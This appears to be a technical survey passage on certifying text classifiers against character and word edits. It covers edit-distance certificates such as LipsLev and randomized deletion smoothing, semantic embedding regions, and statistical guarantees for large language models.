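The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. "Cat" and "cats" are at distance 1, and so are "now" and "not". To compute it, let s and s' be the first characters of S and S', and let R and R' be what remains after removing them:

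```
one string is empty:   Lev(S, S') = length of the other string
s = s':                Lev(S, S') = Lev(R, R')
otherwise:             Lev(S, S') = 1 + min( Lev(R, S'), Lev(S, R'), Lev(R, R') )
```

The three options in the last line are a deletion, an insertion and a substitution.

*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes that this distance is a metric. It is zero only between identical strings. It is symmetric because a deletion undoes an insertion, an insertion undoes a deletion, and a substitution undoes a substitution. The triangle inequality holds because the edits from x to x' followed by those from x' to x'' turn x into x''.

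No norm induces edit distance, because a norm measures the difference x − x', and strings can't be subtracted or scaled. Replacing each character with a vector doesn't solve this, since strings of different lengths then lie in spaces of different dimensions. Even for strings of equal length, comparing position by position can overstate the difference. The strings "abcdefgh" and "habcdefg" differ in all eight positions, but two edits turn one into the other. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) make the same objection in *RS-Del*, noting that l_p balls exclude sequences that are only slightly misaligned.

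The terminology is not quite standard. *On the Size of Balls and Anticodes of Small Diameter* (2022) uses "Levenshtein distance" when only insertions and deletions are allowed, so a substitution counts as two steps, and "edit distance" when a substitution counts as one.

### How many strings the ball contains

Take a string of 100 characters over an alphabet of 27, the letters and a space. The ball of radius 1 contains:

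- the string itself;
- 100 × 26 = 2,600 strings with one substitution;
- 101 × 27 − 100 = 2,627 strings with one insertion, because doubling a letter gives the same result whether the copy goes before or after it;
- at most 100 strings with one deletion.

The total is at most 5,328. It is smaller if the string has identical adjacent letters, since deleting either "o" from "book" gives "bok". A string of 100 identical letters has only 5,229 strings in its ball, so the size of the ball depends on its centre.

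The count grows quickly with the radius. The table includes only the strings that differ from the original in exactly r positions, so its counts are lower bounds on the size of the ball.

| Radius r | Strings with r substitutions | Time at a million strings per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,600 | 3 milliseconds |
| 2 | 3.3 million | 3 seconds |
| 3 | 2.8 billion | 47 minutes |
| 4 | 1.8 trillion | 21 days |
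| 5 | 890 trillion | 28 years |

Inserting two characters gives another 3.5 million strings at radius 2. Exact formulas for the size of the whole ball are rare, but *Computable Bounds and Monte Carlo Estimates of the Expected Edit Distance* (2022) proves an upper bound on the number of strings in the ball that have the original length. For radius 2 this bound is 3,683,800, and substitutions alone produce 3,348,801 strings.

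Testing every string is therefore feasible at radius 1 but rarely at larger radii. In a program file, each position can hold any of 256 byte values, and Huang and colleagues calculate that the ball of radius 128 around a 10-kilobyte file contains more than 10^606 files.

### Why interval bounds fail

Interval propagation needs a fixed number of inputs. Splitting the ball by length, as described earlier, meets this requirement, but a second difficulty remains.

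Suppose that any one character in the string may change. Each of the 100 positions could then hold any of the 27 characters, so the interval at every position must include all 27 character vectors. The resulting box contains every string of length 100, about 10^143 in total, although the neighbourhood has only 2,601. No useful classifier gives every string in the box the same class. The same problem arose with transport distance, where the smallest box around a digit contained the blank image.

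Linear bound propagation could avoid the box, because dynamic programming can minimise a linear function over the strings of a fixed length within r edits of x. But the bounds would again have to hold on the convex hull of these strings, which here contains blends of many different strings.

Another workaround runs the first layers on every string in the ball, until the network has pooled each string into one vector, and then draws a box around those vectors. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, tested this method with insertions and deletions and found it slightly slower than running the whole network on every string, which gives an exact answer.

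### LipsLev

The same paper introduces LipsLev, which applies the margin certificate described earlier to Levenshtein distance. The network turns each character into a vector, passes the sequence through convolutional layers with ReLUs, sums the results over all positions, and computes the class scores from that sum. LipsLev requires a bound G on how much one edit can change the margin.

Levenshtein distance applies only to characters, but the later layers work on sequences of real vectors. To bound each layer, Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore use the ERP distance (edit distance with real penalty), which Chen and Ng introduced in 2004. It also looks for the cheapest series of edits, but the costs depend on the vectors:

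```
insert or delete a vector a:   ||a||_p
replace a with b:              ||a − b||_p
```

If each character is a one-hot vector (a single 1 and zeros elsewhere) and p = ∞, every edit adds 1 to the distance, so ERP equals Levenshtein distance. ERP is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, but it is not a metric because inserting a zero vector adds nothing to the distance.

The published bound multiplies three kinds of constant:

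1. For the character vectors, the constant is the largest length of any vector or the largest distance between two of them, whichever is greater. This is the most that one edit can cost after the first step.
2. A convolution combines q neighbouring vectors, multiplying the i-th by a matrix K_i. Its constant is ||K_1|| + … + ||K_q||, where ||K_i|| is the most that K_i can stretch a vector. A ReLU has constant 1, and so does the sum over positions.
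3. For the last layer, the constant is the dual norm of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors.

The certified radius is margin/G, rounded down. If margin/G is a whole number, strings at exactly that distance could produce a tie. Suppose the character vectors have constant 2, the ten matrices of one convolution have norm 0.05 each, and the last layer has constant 3. Then G = 2 × (10 × 0.05) × 3 = 3, and a sentence with a margin of 7.4 has a certified radius of 7.4/3 ≈ 2.47, rounded down to 2.

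Normal training makes G far too large for certification. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, ordinary networks reached 86% to 89% accuracy, but their G was between 129 and 2,850 and the method certified none of their predictions. LipsLev divides each layer's output by that layer's Lipschitz constant during training. This limits G to 1, but it reduced accuracy to between 63% and 67%.

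The table shows the best results on AG-News, where the task is to assign each news item to one of four topics. The network that achieved them had 74.80% accuracy on unchanged text. The attack row shows how many items the strongest known attack failed to break, so it is an upper bound on true robustness.

| Method | Correct and robust at distance 1 | At distance 2 | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|
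| Attack (upper bound) | 62.20% | 46.47% | 7.3 s |
| Testing every string | 62.07% | too slow | 29.1 s |
| Intervals after pooling | 29.10% | not supported | 31.5 s |
| LipsLev | 38.80% | 13.93% | 0.0097 s |

LipsLev is about 3,000 times faster than exhaustive testing here. Across the four datasets, the factor ranges from about 900 to 140,000. The paper describes the gain as four to seven orders of magnitude, which is more than its timings support.

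### An error in the convolution constant

The constant for convolutions is correct for substitutions but not for insertions and deletions. Replacing one vector changes q outputs of the convolution, each through a different matrix K_i, so the norms add up as claimed. An insertion also shifts every later vector by one place, so several inputs to an output that combines vectors from both sides of the insertion can change at once.

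A convolution that adds neighbouring numbers turns the sequence (1, 1) into (1, 2, 1), and (1, 0, 1) into (1, 1, 1, 1). The inputs are at ERP distance zero, because inserting a zero adds nothing to the distance, but the outputs are at distance 2. No finite constant times the input distance can therefore bound the output distance. The published proof assumes that the same alignment of the two output sequences is best for all q matrices, which can be false after an insertion.

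The final bound on the margin can fail too. Let "a" have the value 1 and "b" the value −1, and let a single filter of length 10 have weights 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on. These two strings are one edit apart:

```
ababababaababababa     sum after ReLU: 65
abababababababababa    sum after ReLU: 95
```

The published constant is 10 × 2 = 20, but the sums differ by 30. If both strings also contain a long stretch of other text, a second filter with a small weight can lower both margins by about 70 while barely changing G. The longer string then has a margin of about 25 and a published radius of 1, but its neighbour belongs to the other class.

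For networks with one convolutional layer, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues used in their main experiments, a larger constant repairs the proof. Choose any position c in the filter and replace the sum of norms with

```
Σ (1 + |i − c|)·||K_i||.
```

This comes from pairing the outputs around the insertion with the outputs before it, which leaves one output unpaired. Bounding a single edit is enough, because r edits can change the margin by at most r times that bound. For ten matrices of equal norm, the new constant is 3.5 times the published one. In the numerical example, G rises from 3 to 10.5 and the certified radius falls from 2 to 0.

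The 38.80% figure is still plausible, because exhaustive testing found that 62.07% of the items are robust at distance 1. No such check exists at distance 2, so the 13.93% figure is proven only for substitutions. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* repeats the published claim that these classifiers have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 under Levenshtein distance.

LipsLev also works only for convolutional networks. Language models are difficult to handle partly because attention has no Lipschitz bound on unbounded inputs. Their tokenizers also group characters into longer units called tokens, so changing one letter can alter how the model splits the surrounding text. Adding convolutional layers reduced both ordinary and verified accuracy.

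### Why deleting tokens covers every kind of edit

RS-Del (Huang et al., 2023) uses randomized smoothing and needs no knowledge of the network's layers. It makes many copies of the input, deletes each token in each copy independently with probability p, runs the network on what remains of each copy, and takes a vote over the predictions. A token can be a byte, a character or a word.

It may seem that deletions alone could not protect against insertions or substitutions. They can, because deleting the tokens in which two texts differ makes the texts identical. Let x' be x with r tokens replaced. Use the same random choices for the tokens that x and x' share, and also for each replaced token and its replacement. With probability p^r, all r altered tokens disappear, and the network then receives the same remnant from both texts. The votes can differ only in the remaining cases. If μ is the probability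 of a vote for class y at x, then

```
probability of a vote for y at x' ≥ μ − (1 − p^r).
```

With two classes, y still wins if the right-hand side is above 1/2. The certified radius is therefore

```
r = ⌊ log(1.5 − μ) / log p ⌋.
```

For p = 0.9 and μ = 0.95, this gives 5. Huang and colleagues use the longest subsequence that the two texts share to prove that the formula holds for any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that substitutions are the worst case because each one lowers the guaranteed score of the winning class and raises the possible score of its rival, without the compensating factor that applies to pure insertions or deletions.

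Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, extend the method to more than two classes. If μ' is the probability of a vote for the second-placed class, that class can gain at most 1 − p^r while the winner loses at most 1 − p^r. The lead μ − μ' must exceed twice this amount, which gives

```
r = ⌊ log(1 − (μ − μ')/2) / log p ⌋.
```

Even with a unanimous vote, the radius r is limited because p^r must stay above 1/2. The largest possible radius is 6 for p = 0.9, 13 for p = 0.95 and 138 for p = 0.995, so certifying more edits requires deleting more of the text.

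### When only some edits are allowed

In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) point out that edit distance is no longer symmetric if it allows deletions without insertions, or the reverse. For example, three deletions turn "cats" into "c", but no number of deletions turns "c" into "cats". Their proofs don't rely on symmetry, so the method still works, but the asymmetry affects what a certificate means.

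Restricting the edits gives different bounds. The table again uses p = 0.9 and μ = 0.95.

| How x' differs from x | Lower bound on the vote for y at x' | Certified r |
|---|---|---|
| r tokens replaced | μ − 1 + p^r | 5 |
| r tokens added | μ·p^r | 6 |
| r tokens missing | (μ − 1 + p^r)/p^r | 21 |

Suppose that a spammer can only add words to a message. When a filter receives x, the original is x with some words removed, and the radius within which the filter is guaranteed to give the original the same class is 21. If we start from the original instead and consider what the spammer could turn it into, the radius is only 6. A one-way distance separates these two guarantees, as it does for dirt on a lens.

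RS-Del and CERT-ED count the edits that turn the other text into x, while AdaptDel counts those that turn x into the other text. A certificate for "deletions only" therefore covers longer texts in the first two papers and shorter texts in the third. The direction makes no difference when all three kinds of edit are allowed.

### Results on malware and text

The first application was malware detection, where an attacker can insert bytes into a program as well as overwrite existing ones. Huang and colleagues smoothed MalConv, a convolutional network that reads a program's raw bytes. With 99.5% of the bytes deleted, accuracy on one dataset fell from 98.9% to 96.5%, and the median certified radius was 137 bytes, almost the maximum of 138 for that deletion rate. At 99.9%, the median rose to 688 bytes, but accuracy dropped to 83.7%.

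To judge whether such radii are useful, they ran a standard set of hand-written detection rules on a sample of programs. In 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule, so an attacker could evade most of those rules by editing that few bytes. The smoothed network was correct and certified at a distance of 128 bytes for 91% of test files.

For text, CERT-ED deletes whole words and uses RoBERTa, a transformer, as the underlying classifier. On AG-News with 80% of the words deleted, accuracy was 93.33%, compared with 94.84% without smoothing, and the median certified radius was two words. A radius of two covers any single-character edit, because such an edit changes at most two words, as when an added space splits one word in two. On a spam dataset and an unreliable news dataset, the median radius with 90% deletion was six words, the largest possible at that rate.

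### Deletion rates that depend on length

A fixed rate treats short and long texts alike. Deleting 90% of a 20-word message leaves two words, but a 1,000-word review still has about 100, more than the classifier probably needs. AdaptDel therefore deletes a larger share of longer texts:

```
deletion rate = max(p_min, 1 − k/length)
```

Above a certain length, this keeps about k words on average. For IMDB film reviews, Huang and colleagues used p_min = 0.9 and k = 23. A 1,000-word review then loses 97.7% of its words, and the largest possible radius for substitutions rises from 6 to 29.

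The fixed-rate proof doesn't apply here because an attacker who adds a word also changes the deletion rate. The learned ellipsoids for images had a similar problem, but AdaptDel's proof accounts for the change directly. For each possible number of insertions, deletions and substitutions, it calculates the new length and rate, then finds the lowest score that any classifier consistent with the observed votes could have. The certificate therefore covers the deployed system, which sets a new rate for each text.

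A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and uses training data to choose how many words to keep for each group. The table compares mean certified radii in words, with accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | CERT-ED, 90% deleted | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (five-star ratings) | 0.75 (58.57%) | 0.99 (56.98%) | 0.77 (56.22%) |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 2.35 (88.26%) | 2.86 (87.99%) | 2.77 (88.06%) |
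| SpamAssassin (email) | 5.03 (97.81%) | 6.25 (97.73%) | 12.35 (96.93%) |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 4.94 (98.20%) | 5.65 (97.88%) | 10.69 (95.09%) |

Huang and colleagues report that the mean radius improved by over 50% on average. Most of this gain comes from AdaptDel+ on the last two datasets, where the radius more than doubled. The length formula alone raised the mean radius by 14% to 32%.

They also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a 200-word text and a vocabulary of about 50,000 words, this corresponds to only about five or six more edited words, because each additional edit multiplies the count by roughly a million.

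A higher minimum rate still increases robustness but lowers accuracy. On IMDB, raising it from 50% to 95% increased AdaptDel's mean radius from 0.34 to 4.26 words and reduced accuracy from 94.64% to 85.25%.

### Comparing the two approaches

| | LipsLev | Randomized deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | No randomness, but the published constant is valid only for substitutions | Correct with 95% confidence in the text experiments, and only for the smoothed classifier |
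| Cost per text | One run of the network, about 0.01 s or less on most datasets | 5,000 runs, about 2 to 5 s with RoBERTa |
| Network | Convolutional, about 150,000 filter weights in most experiments | Any classifier, including RoBERTa with about 125 million parameters |
| Accuracy on unchanged AG-News text | 65% to 75% | 93% |

The 95% confidence applies to each certificate separately, so up to one in twenty could be wrong. More samples or a slightly smaller radius would raise it.

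Direct comparisons of RS-Del and LipsLev are hard to interpret. Abad Rocamora and colleagues applied RS-Del to the AG-News network they had trained for LipsLev and certified 4.60% of items at distance 1, compared with 38.80% for LipsLev. Huang and colleagues, however, train their networks on texts with deletions, because ordinary classifiers usually do badly under smoothing. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also deleted 90% of the characters, which leaves little text in a short news item. On SST-2, RS-Del certified more sentences than LipsLev even under these conditions.

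Of the two methods, only randomized deletion applies to modern language classifiers. Once LipsLev's constant has been corrected, its speed would be an advantage for checking many texts with a small network.

### When one edit reverses the meaning

Edit distance does not account for meaning. Changing one character turns "The drug is now safe" into "The drug is not safe". A classifier that decides whether the drug is safe should put these sentences in different classes, and if it does so correctly, its robustness radius is 0 at each. A certificate of radius 1 at either sentence would prove that the classifier is wrong about at least one of them.

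In the RS-Del paper, Huang and colleagues raise this objection against word substitutions, using "likes" and "hates" as the example, and mention that other researchers allow only synonyms for this reason. They acknowledge in later papers that it also affects their own distance. CERT-ED notes that a single adjective can decide the sentiment of a review, while fake news detection usually depends on features spread across the whole text. AdaptDel calls edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

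If random deletion removes each word with probability 0.9, the word "not" survives in only one in ten copies of the text, so its presence can change the classifier's vote by at most 10 percentage points. This limit makes the certificate possible, but it also prevents the classifier from relying on any single word. CERT-ED lost the most accuracy on film reviews, 5.2 percentage points, and Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to the influence of single words such as "not".

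The distance can also be too large. "The film was dreadful" and "I hated every minute of this movie" express much the same opinion, but almost every word differs. A radius large enough to include such a paraphrase would also include many sentences with the opposite meaning.

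## Closeness of meaning

Under edit distance, "The drug is now safe" is close to "The drug is not safe", while two hostile reviews of the same film are far apart. A distance based on meaning should do the reverse. Nobody has an exact formula for such a distance, so researchers approximate it with distances between the vectors inside a language model, lists of synonyms, or sets of paraphrases written by another program.

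### What the distance has to supply

A certificate over a ball of texts is useful only if the distance supplies five things:

- a defined set of texts, so that "every text within ε" refers to something definite;
- a value that a program can compute, or at least a lower bound on it;
- a ball that an algorithm can list, enclose or describe;
- a correct answer that stays the same throughout the ball;
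- independence from the model under test.

The last requirement is easy to overlook. Suppose a classifier's own embedding gives "now" and "not" the same vector. The two sentences about the drug are then at distance zero, so the classifier treats them alike and a certificate covers both. The proof is correct even though the classifier is wrong about one of the sentences. The distance can't be used to detect this error because it is computed from the same embedding that caused it.

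Edit distance has every property on this list except that it doesn't guarantee that nearby inputs share the same correct answer. The properties it does have allowed Abad Rocamora and colleagues, among others, to base certificates on it. Distances that track meaning more closely usually lack at least one of the other properties.

### Balls around embeddings

An embedding maps each word, or a whole sentence, to a vector. Every verifier can handle an l_∞ ball around that vector, but hardly any of the vectors in the ball correspond to texts. The ball contains infinitely many vectors, while a vocabulary of 50,000 words gives only about 10^47 ten-word sequences.

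Cordeiro and colleagues describe this embedding gap for neural networks in general. If an input can only be "yes" or "no", encoded as 0 and 1, a verifier usually receives the whole interval from 0 to 1, which includes meaningless values such as 0.97. Restricting the input to 0 or 1 would be exact, but each such constraint adds cases for the verifier to check.

A proof about vectors carries over to texts. If a network gives every vector in a set S the same class, the complete system gives that class to every text whose embedding lies in S. A program can embed a particular text to check whether it qualifies, but nobody knows in advance which texts do. A verifier may reject S because of a vector that no text produces. Flinkow and colleagues also note that a set around a sentence embedding can contain no other sentence's embedding. If a verifier accepts such a set, the certificate is true but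 covers only the original sentence.

The texts in the ball may not be close in meaning to the original. Embeddings reflect the contexts in which words occur, and opposites often occur in similar contexts. *The King is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2021) points out that "good" and "bad" can therefore be close together. If "bad" is closer to "good" than "excellent" is, any ball around "good" that contains "excellent" also contains "bad".

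Real paraphrases can also lie outside a small ball. In *Same Question, Different Words*, Fu and Barez (2025) observed that the phrasings a language model handles worst have drifted in embedding space. They trained models on learned perturbations of the embedding, which improved the worst-case win rate by 0.5 to 4 percentage points but provided no certificate.

### Cosine distance

Researchers often compare embeddings by cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, as in DreamSim. It violates the triangle inequality. For three vectors in a plane, at 0°, 45° and 90°:

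```
from 0° to 45°:    1 − cos 45° ≈ 0.29
from 45° to 90°:   1 − cos 45° ≈ 0.29
from 0° to 90°:    1 − cos 90° = 1
```

The two short steps add up to 0.58, which is less than 1. The distance also ignores length, so v and 2v are at distance zero. For ε between 0 and 1, the ball is an unbounded cone with its tip at the origin, so no finite box encloses it. A linear function w·v has no minimum over this cone unless it is non-negative everywhere on the cone.

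Both problems are easy to fix. If every embedding has length 1, the ball is a cap on the unit sphere and fits inside an l_2 ball of radius √(2ε). The angle between embeddings is a metric on the sphere, and two 45° steps in the same direction add up to exactly 90°.

The missing triangle inequality matters in practice. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar et al., 2024) keeps a generated paraphrase if its cosine similarity to the original is above 0.6, an angle below about 53°. Two paraphrases that pass can be almost 106° apart, so their cosine similarity to each other can be negative.

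Neither remedy makes the distance a better measure of closeness in meaning. An embedding is a learned function, so distances based on it may also be vulnerable to the kinds of attacks that work on learned image distances.

### Synonym sets

A synonym list gives each word a finite set of permitted replacements. The neighbourhood of a sentence contains every sentence these replacements can produce, and the distance can be the number of words replaced. This definition meets most of the requirements. The set of texts is well defined, a program can compute the distance, people can compile the list without consulting the model, and verifiers can treat the set like the discrete neighbourhoods described earlier.

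Casadio and colleagues list 16 earlier verification methods for text. Twelve of them change, delete or otherwise perturb words or characters, and the other four use balls around embeddings. None uses paraphrases of whole sentences.

Whether a replacement changes the correct answer depends on the sentence and the task. Casadio and colleagues mention that changing "good" to "best" can alter whether one sentence follows from another. Someone therefore has to check the list of replacements against the task, which is harder when the list is long. Small changes of meaning can also add up over repeated replacements, as in going from "hot" to "warm" to "mild" to "cool".

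The larger limitation is that word-by-word replacement does not reach every sentence with a similar meaning. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska observe that a model robust around "the movie was good" also handles "the film was nice", but this does not guarantee that it handles "an enjoyable thriller". No word-by-word replacement turns the first sentence into the last.

### Continuous, discrete and semantic robustness

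La Malfa and Kwiatkowska distinguish three properties. Let x be the embedding of a text, f the classifier and R a rule that produces new texts from an old one.

```
continuous:  f(v) = f(x) for every vector v with ||v − x||_p ≤ ε
discrete:    f(v) = f(x) for every such v that is the embedding of a text
semantic:    average performance on the texts produced by R ≥ p − τ
```

In the third line, p is the model's performance on the task as a whole and τ is a tolerance.

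Continuous robustness implies discrete robustness because the vectors in the second line are a subset of those in the first. The converse is false. Suppose −1 and 1 are the only word embeddings in the earlier example with margin |v| − 0.5. The model is then discretely robust at radius 2 but not continuously robust, because the margin is negative at 0. A certificate over the ball is therefore sufficient but not necessary for robustness on the texts in it.

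Besides using a different distance, semantic robustness requires good performance only on average, whereas the other two properties allow no exceptions. If performance means accuracy, with p = 0.9 and τ = 0.05, a model may fail on 150 of 1,000 generated texts, and an attacker can choose one of those 150. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska state that their notion can express discrete robustness, since a rule may replace words with their neighbours. However, for n texts that count equally, an average accuracy of at least p − τ rules out every error only if p − τ is above 1 − 1/n, which is 0.999 for 1,000 texts.

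Semantic robustness also requires the correct answer, which may differ from the original one. For example, a rule that negates a film review turns "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good" or "a bad film", and the correct class changes from positive to negative. Classification robustness over the set of reviews this rule produces would require the model to make mistakes, whatever distance defines the set. Semantic robustness is closer here to equivariance, where a known change to the input should produce a known change in the output.

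To decide which texts a rule may produce, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska assume an ideal judge, which they call an oracle. It always solves the task correctly and rejects texts to which the task does not apply, such as a recipe for mushroom risotto among film reviews. In practice, people or sentence templates must replace the oracle. A template such as "It is false that this [genre] movie is very [positive word]" has a fixed correct label.

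### Testing robustness to linguistic rules

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska trained small classifiers on SST-2, the film-review sentences used to test LipsLev, and tested them on template sentences with negation, mixed sentiment or sarcasm. They trained 20 networks of each of four types, all with about 40,000 parameters, then fine-tuned them on extra sentences containing the phenomenon being tested. The table gives average accuracy in percent before and after fine-tuning. The last column is for one BERT model, a much larger pretrained transformer, trained on SST-2 without the extra sentences.

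| Phenomenon | Fully connected | Convolutional | LSTM (recurrent) | Self-attention | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 40 → 41 | 40 → 42 | 48 → 64 | 48 → 60 | 79 |
| Mixed sentiment | 47 → 49 | 50 → 53 | 51 → 64 | 55 → 56 | 70 |
| Sarcasm | 51 → 53 | 47 → 47 | 56 → 48 | 52 → 62 | 85 |

The small networks had about 90% accuracy on ordinary test sentences, but on these phenomena they did little better than guessing between two classes, and sometimes worse. BERT also had 90% accuracy on SST-2, so ordinary test accuracy did not predict the difference in performance on these phenomena. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska suspect that BERT's pretraining matters more than its depth. A very deep LSTM without pretraining also reached 90% on SST-2 but only 58% on negation.

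They also trained networks for continuous robustness with interval bound propagation, at l_∞ radii of 0.001 and 0.01. On mixed sentiment, the accuracy of the fully connected networks fell from 47% to 29% and 28%. On negation, the accuracy of the convolutional networks rose from 38% to 50% and 47%, which is no better than guessing. This supports the claim that robustness in a ball does not bring robustness to linguistic rules. But the embedding had a diameter of about 3.17, so the balls were tiny and probably contained few words other than the original. The experiment is weaker evidence about balls large enough to include synonyms.

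### From sentences to boxes

Casadio and colleagues try to make the region in embedding space follow the meaning more closely. Their pipeline has five steps:

1. Produce variants of each sentence. Simple rules introduce typing errors or delete, repeat and reorder words, and a language model rephrases whole sentences.
2. Embed the sentence and its variants as vectors.
3. Enclose these vectors in a box.
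4. Train a classifier on the worst vectors that a gradient search finds in each box.
5. Ask a verifier to prove that the classifier gives every vector in the box the right class.

They rotate the coordinates before drawing the boxes, so that the sides follow the directions in which the embeddings vary most. In the earlier example, the smallest upright box around the three points (1, 1), (0.4, 1.6) and (1.8, 0) contains a point where the linear model's margin is −0.2. In the smallest box turned by 45°, the lowest margin is 1.1, so the proof succeeds.

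The convex hull would fit even more tightly. Casadio and colleagues rule it out because computing it takes time proportional to p^(m/2) for p points in m dimensions. Finding the hull's faces takes that long, but a verifier can instead describe the hull with linear constraints on p weights. The drawback of the tight fit is that the hull of seven sentences has at most six dimensions, so a new sentence in a 30-dimensional embedding would almost never lie exactly inside it.

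Casadio and colleagues evaluate the regions with three measures:

- Verifiability is the share of regions on which the verifier proves the right class.
- Generalisability is the share of a given set of sentence variants whose embeddings lie in at least one region.
- Embedding error is the share of regions that contain the embedding of a sentence from another class.

A verifier's success rate alone would reward regions so small that they contain nothing new.

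### Boxes against balls

The tests used two datasets in which a missed question could do harm. R-U-A-Robot contains 6,800 sentences, half of them questions that a chatbot should answer by saying it is not human. The medical dataset contains 2,917 queries, and a chatbot should recognise the medical ones so it can avoid giving advice. The classifier was a small network with 30 inputs and 128 hidden units, placed after a sentence-embedding model.

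The table compares l_∞ balls around each relevant sentence with boxes built from variants of that sentence. The word boxes use word-level changes, and the Polyjuice boxes use sentences generated by the Polyjuice language model. ERAN, unlike Marabou, is an incomplete verifier. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset and region | Verified by ERAN | Verified by Marabou | Marabou, after training on these regions | Variants inside |
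|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-U-A-Robot, ball of radius 0.005 | 88.67 | – | – | 1.95 |
| R-U-A-Robot, ball of radius 0.05 | 0.00 | 1.79 | 18.46 | 38.47 |
| R-U-A-Robot, word boxes | 1.80 | 11.69 | 45.12 | 47.67 |
| Medical, ball of radius 0.005 | 97.86 | – | – | 0.09 |
| Medical, ball of radius 0.05 | 5.00 | 37.96 | 62.57 | 28.49 |
| Medical, Polyjuice boxes | 50.09 | 61.57 | 82.24 | 28.74 |

The smallest balls are easy to verify but contain almost no variants, only 10 of 11,209 on the medical data. The larger balls contain far more variants but are much harder to verify without special training.

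The boxes do better than the larger balls on both measures. Size alone does not explain this, because the word boxes have about the same average volume as the balls of radius 0.05, and the Polyjuice boxes are 200 times larger but still easier to verify. On the medical data, however, the boxes cover only slightly more variants (28.74% against 28.49%).

The last column counts variants in all regions, verified or not. Marabou verified fewer than half of the word boxes even after training, so the share of variants inside verified boxes is probably well below 47.67%. The comparison also favours the boxes over the balls, because some of the variants come from the same word-level operations that Casadio and colleagues used to build the boxes.

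The network was easier to verify after training on the worst vectors in each box than after training on added sentence variants. Adding the extra sentences to the training data lowered Marabou's success rate on the Polyjuice boxes from 61.57% to 38.22%. The rate was 66.22% after worst-case training on the balls and 82.24% after worst-case training on the boxes themselves. This lowered test accuracy by about one percentage point. A newer verifier, αβ-CROWN, proved 88.41% of the same boxes for the same network. Marabou is complete, so it presumably ran out of time on some of the boxes it failed to prove.

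### When a rephrasing changes the class

How well a box captures a sentence's meaning depends on the variants inside it. In a further experiment, Casadio and colleagues replaced Polyjuice with the chatbot Vicuna and prompted it to rephrase each sentence five times. Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which drops the question of whether the user is talking to a human. It also turned the medical query "Hair loss!" into "Baldness is upon thee!"

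Two annotators rated 290 pairs of original and altered sentences. For Vicuna's versions of R-U-A-Robot questions, one annotator judged that 20% had lost the original class, and the other judged that 24% had. On the medical data the figures were 4% and 0%, but the second annotator was unsure about 26%. The two often disagreed about which sentences had changed class, so even people do not agree on exactly when a sentence meets this requirement.

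Casadio and colleagues then measured embedding error on boxes that combined every kind of variant. The highest error was 0.09%, or three R-U-A-Robot boxes out of 3,400, and the medical boxes had none. They conclude that the problem exists but does not seem severe.

The count depends on the network even when the boxes are identical, so it evidently includes only verified boxes. Dividing it by all 3,400 boxes makes the figure look better than it should. Marabou verified 21.89% of the boxes in this case, about 744, so the rate among verified boxes is 0.4%.

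More importantly, the test looks only for variants of sentences that originally belonged to the other class. It does not count questions about being human that left their class when Vicuna rephrased them. Each R-U-A-Robot box is built to enclose about four Vicuna sentences, so if one in five has the wrong class, an average box contains nearly one such sentence. Casadio and colleagues later removed variants with a cosine similarity of 0.6 or less, which discarded a third of Vicuna's versions of these questions when the smallest embedding model measured similarity. They could not tell directly whether these were the right ones to discard.

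The generalisability figures for these combined boxes need similar care. On the medical data, 73.47% of the boxes were verified and 70.6% of the variants lay inside verified boxes. The two figures are probably so close because the variants counted are the same ones used to build the boxes. The two sets of variants are the same size, and before filtering, each variant lies by construction in the box it was used to build. The result is therefore weak evidence about unseen sentences.

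The harm from wrongly including a sentence depends on the task. If a chatbot discloses that it is a machine when nobody asked, the result is only awkward. Casadio and colleagues therefore verify the class whose members must not be missed and accept some false alarms. If the verified class were "safe to answer", the same error would certify dangerous questions as safe.

### Certificates for large language models

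In the combined experiment, the verified classifier took its input from unverified embedding models with 22 million to 2.7 billion parameters. According to Casadio and colleagues, the best verifiers handle networks with tens of millions of parameters. Recent certification methods for large language models mostly treat the network as a black box and estimate how often it behaves well, or analyse only a small part of it.

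*Lumos* (2025) is a typical example of the statistical approach. It describes specifications such as "the response is safe with probability at least 0.99" for prompts drawn from a stated distribution. The method draws prompts independently, counts the good responses and computes a confidence interval.

*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) combines guarantees for single examples into one for a whole population. Suppose each certified example keeps its correct result under a share of at least 1 − φ of random perturbations, and s of m sampled examples are certified. With confidence 1 − ψ, the probability of a correct result on a random example with a random perturbation is at least

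```
(1 − φ)·(s/m − √(ln(2/ψ)/(2m))),
```

or zero if the second factor is negative. For φ = 0.01, ψ = 0.05 and 900 certified examples out of 1,000, this gives about 85%.

Some statistical guarantees explicitly include paraphrases. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) uses five generated paraphrases of each query to test agents that choose software tools. It computes upper bounds on the agents' success rate, which can prove a weakness when they are low but cannot prove robustness. The results also depend on a language-model judge, which agreed with people on 93% of 200 audited outcomes.

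*Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives a coverage guarantee, meaning that a set of candidate answers contains the correct one with a chosen probability. Its scores can use the worst of several paraphrases, but only of those the paraphrasing model generated. The proof assumes that paraphrasing a text twice gives the same distribution as paraphrasing it once. Real paraphrasing can violate this assumption because small shifts in meaning accumulate.

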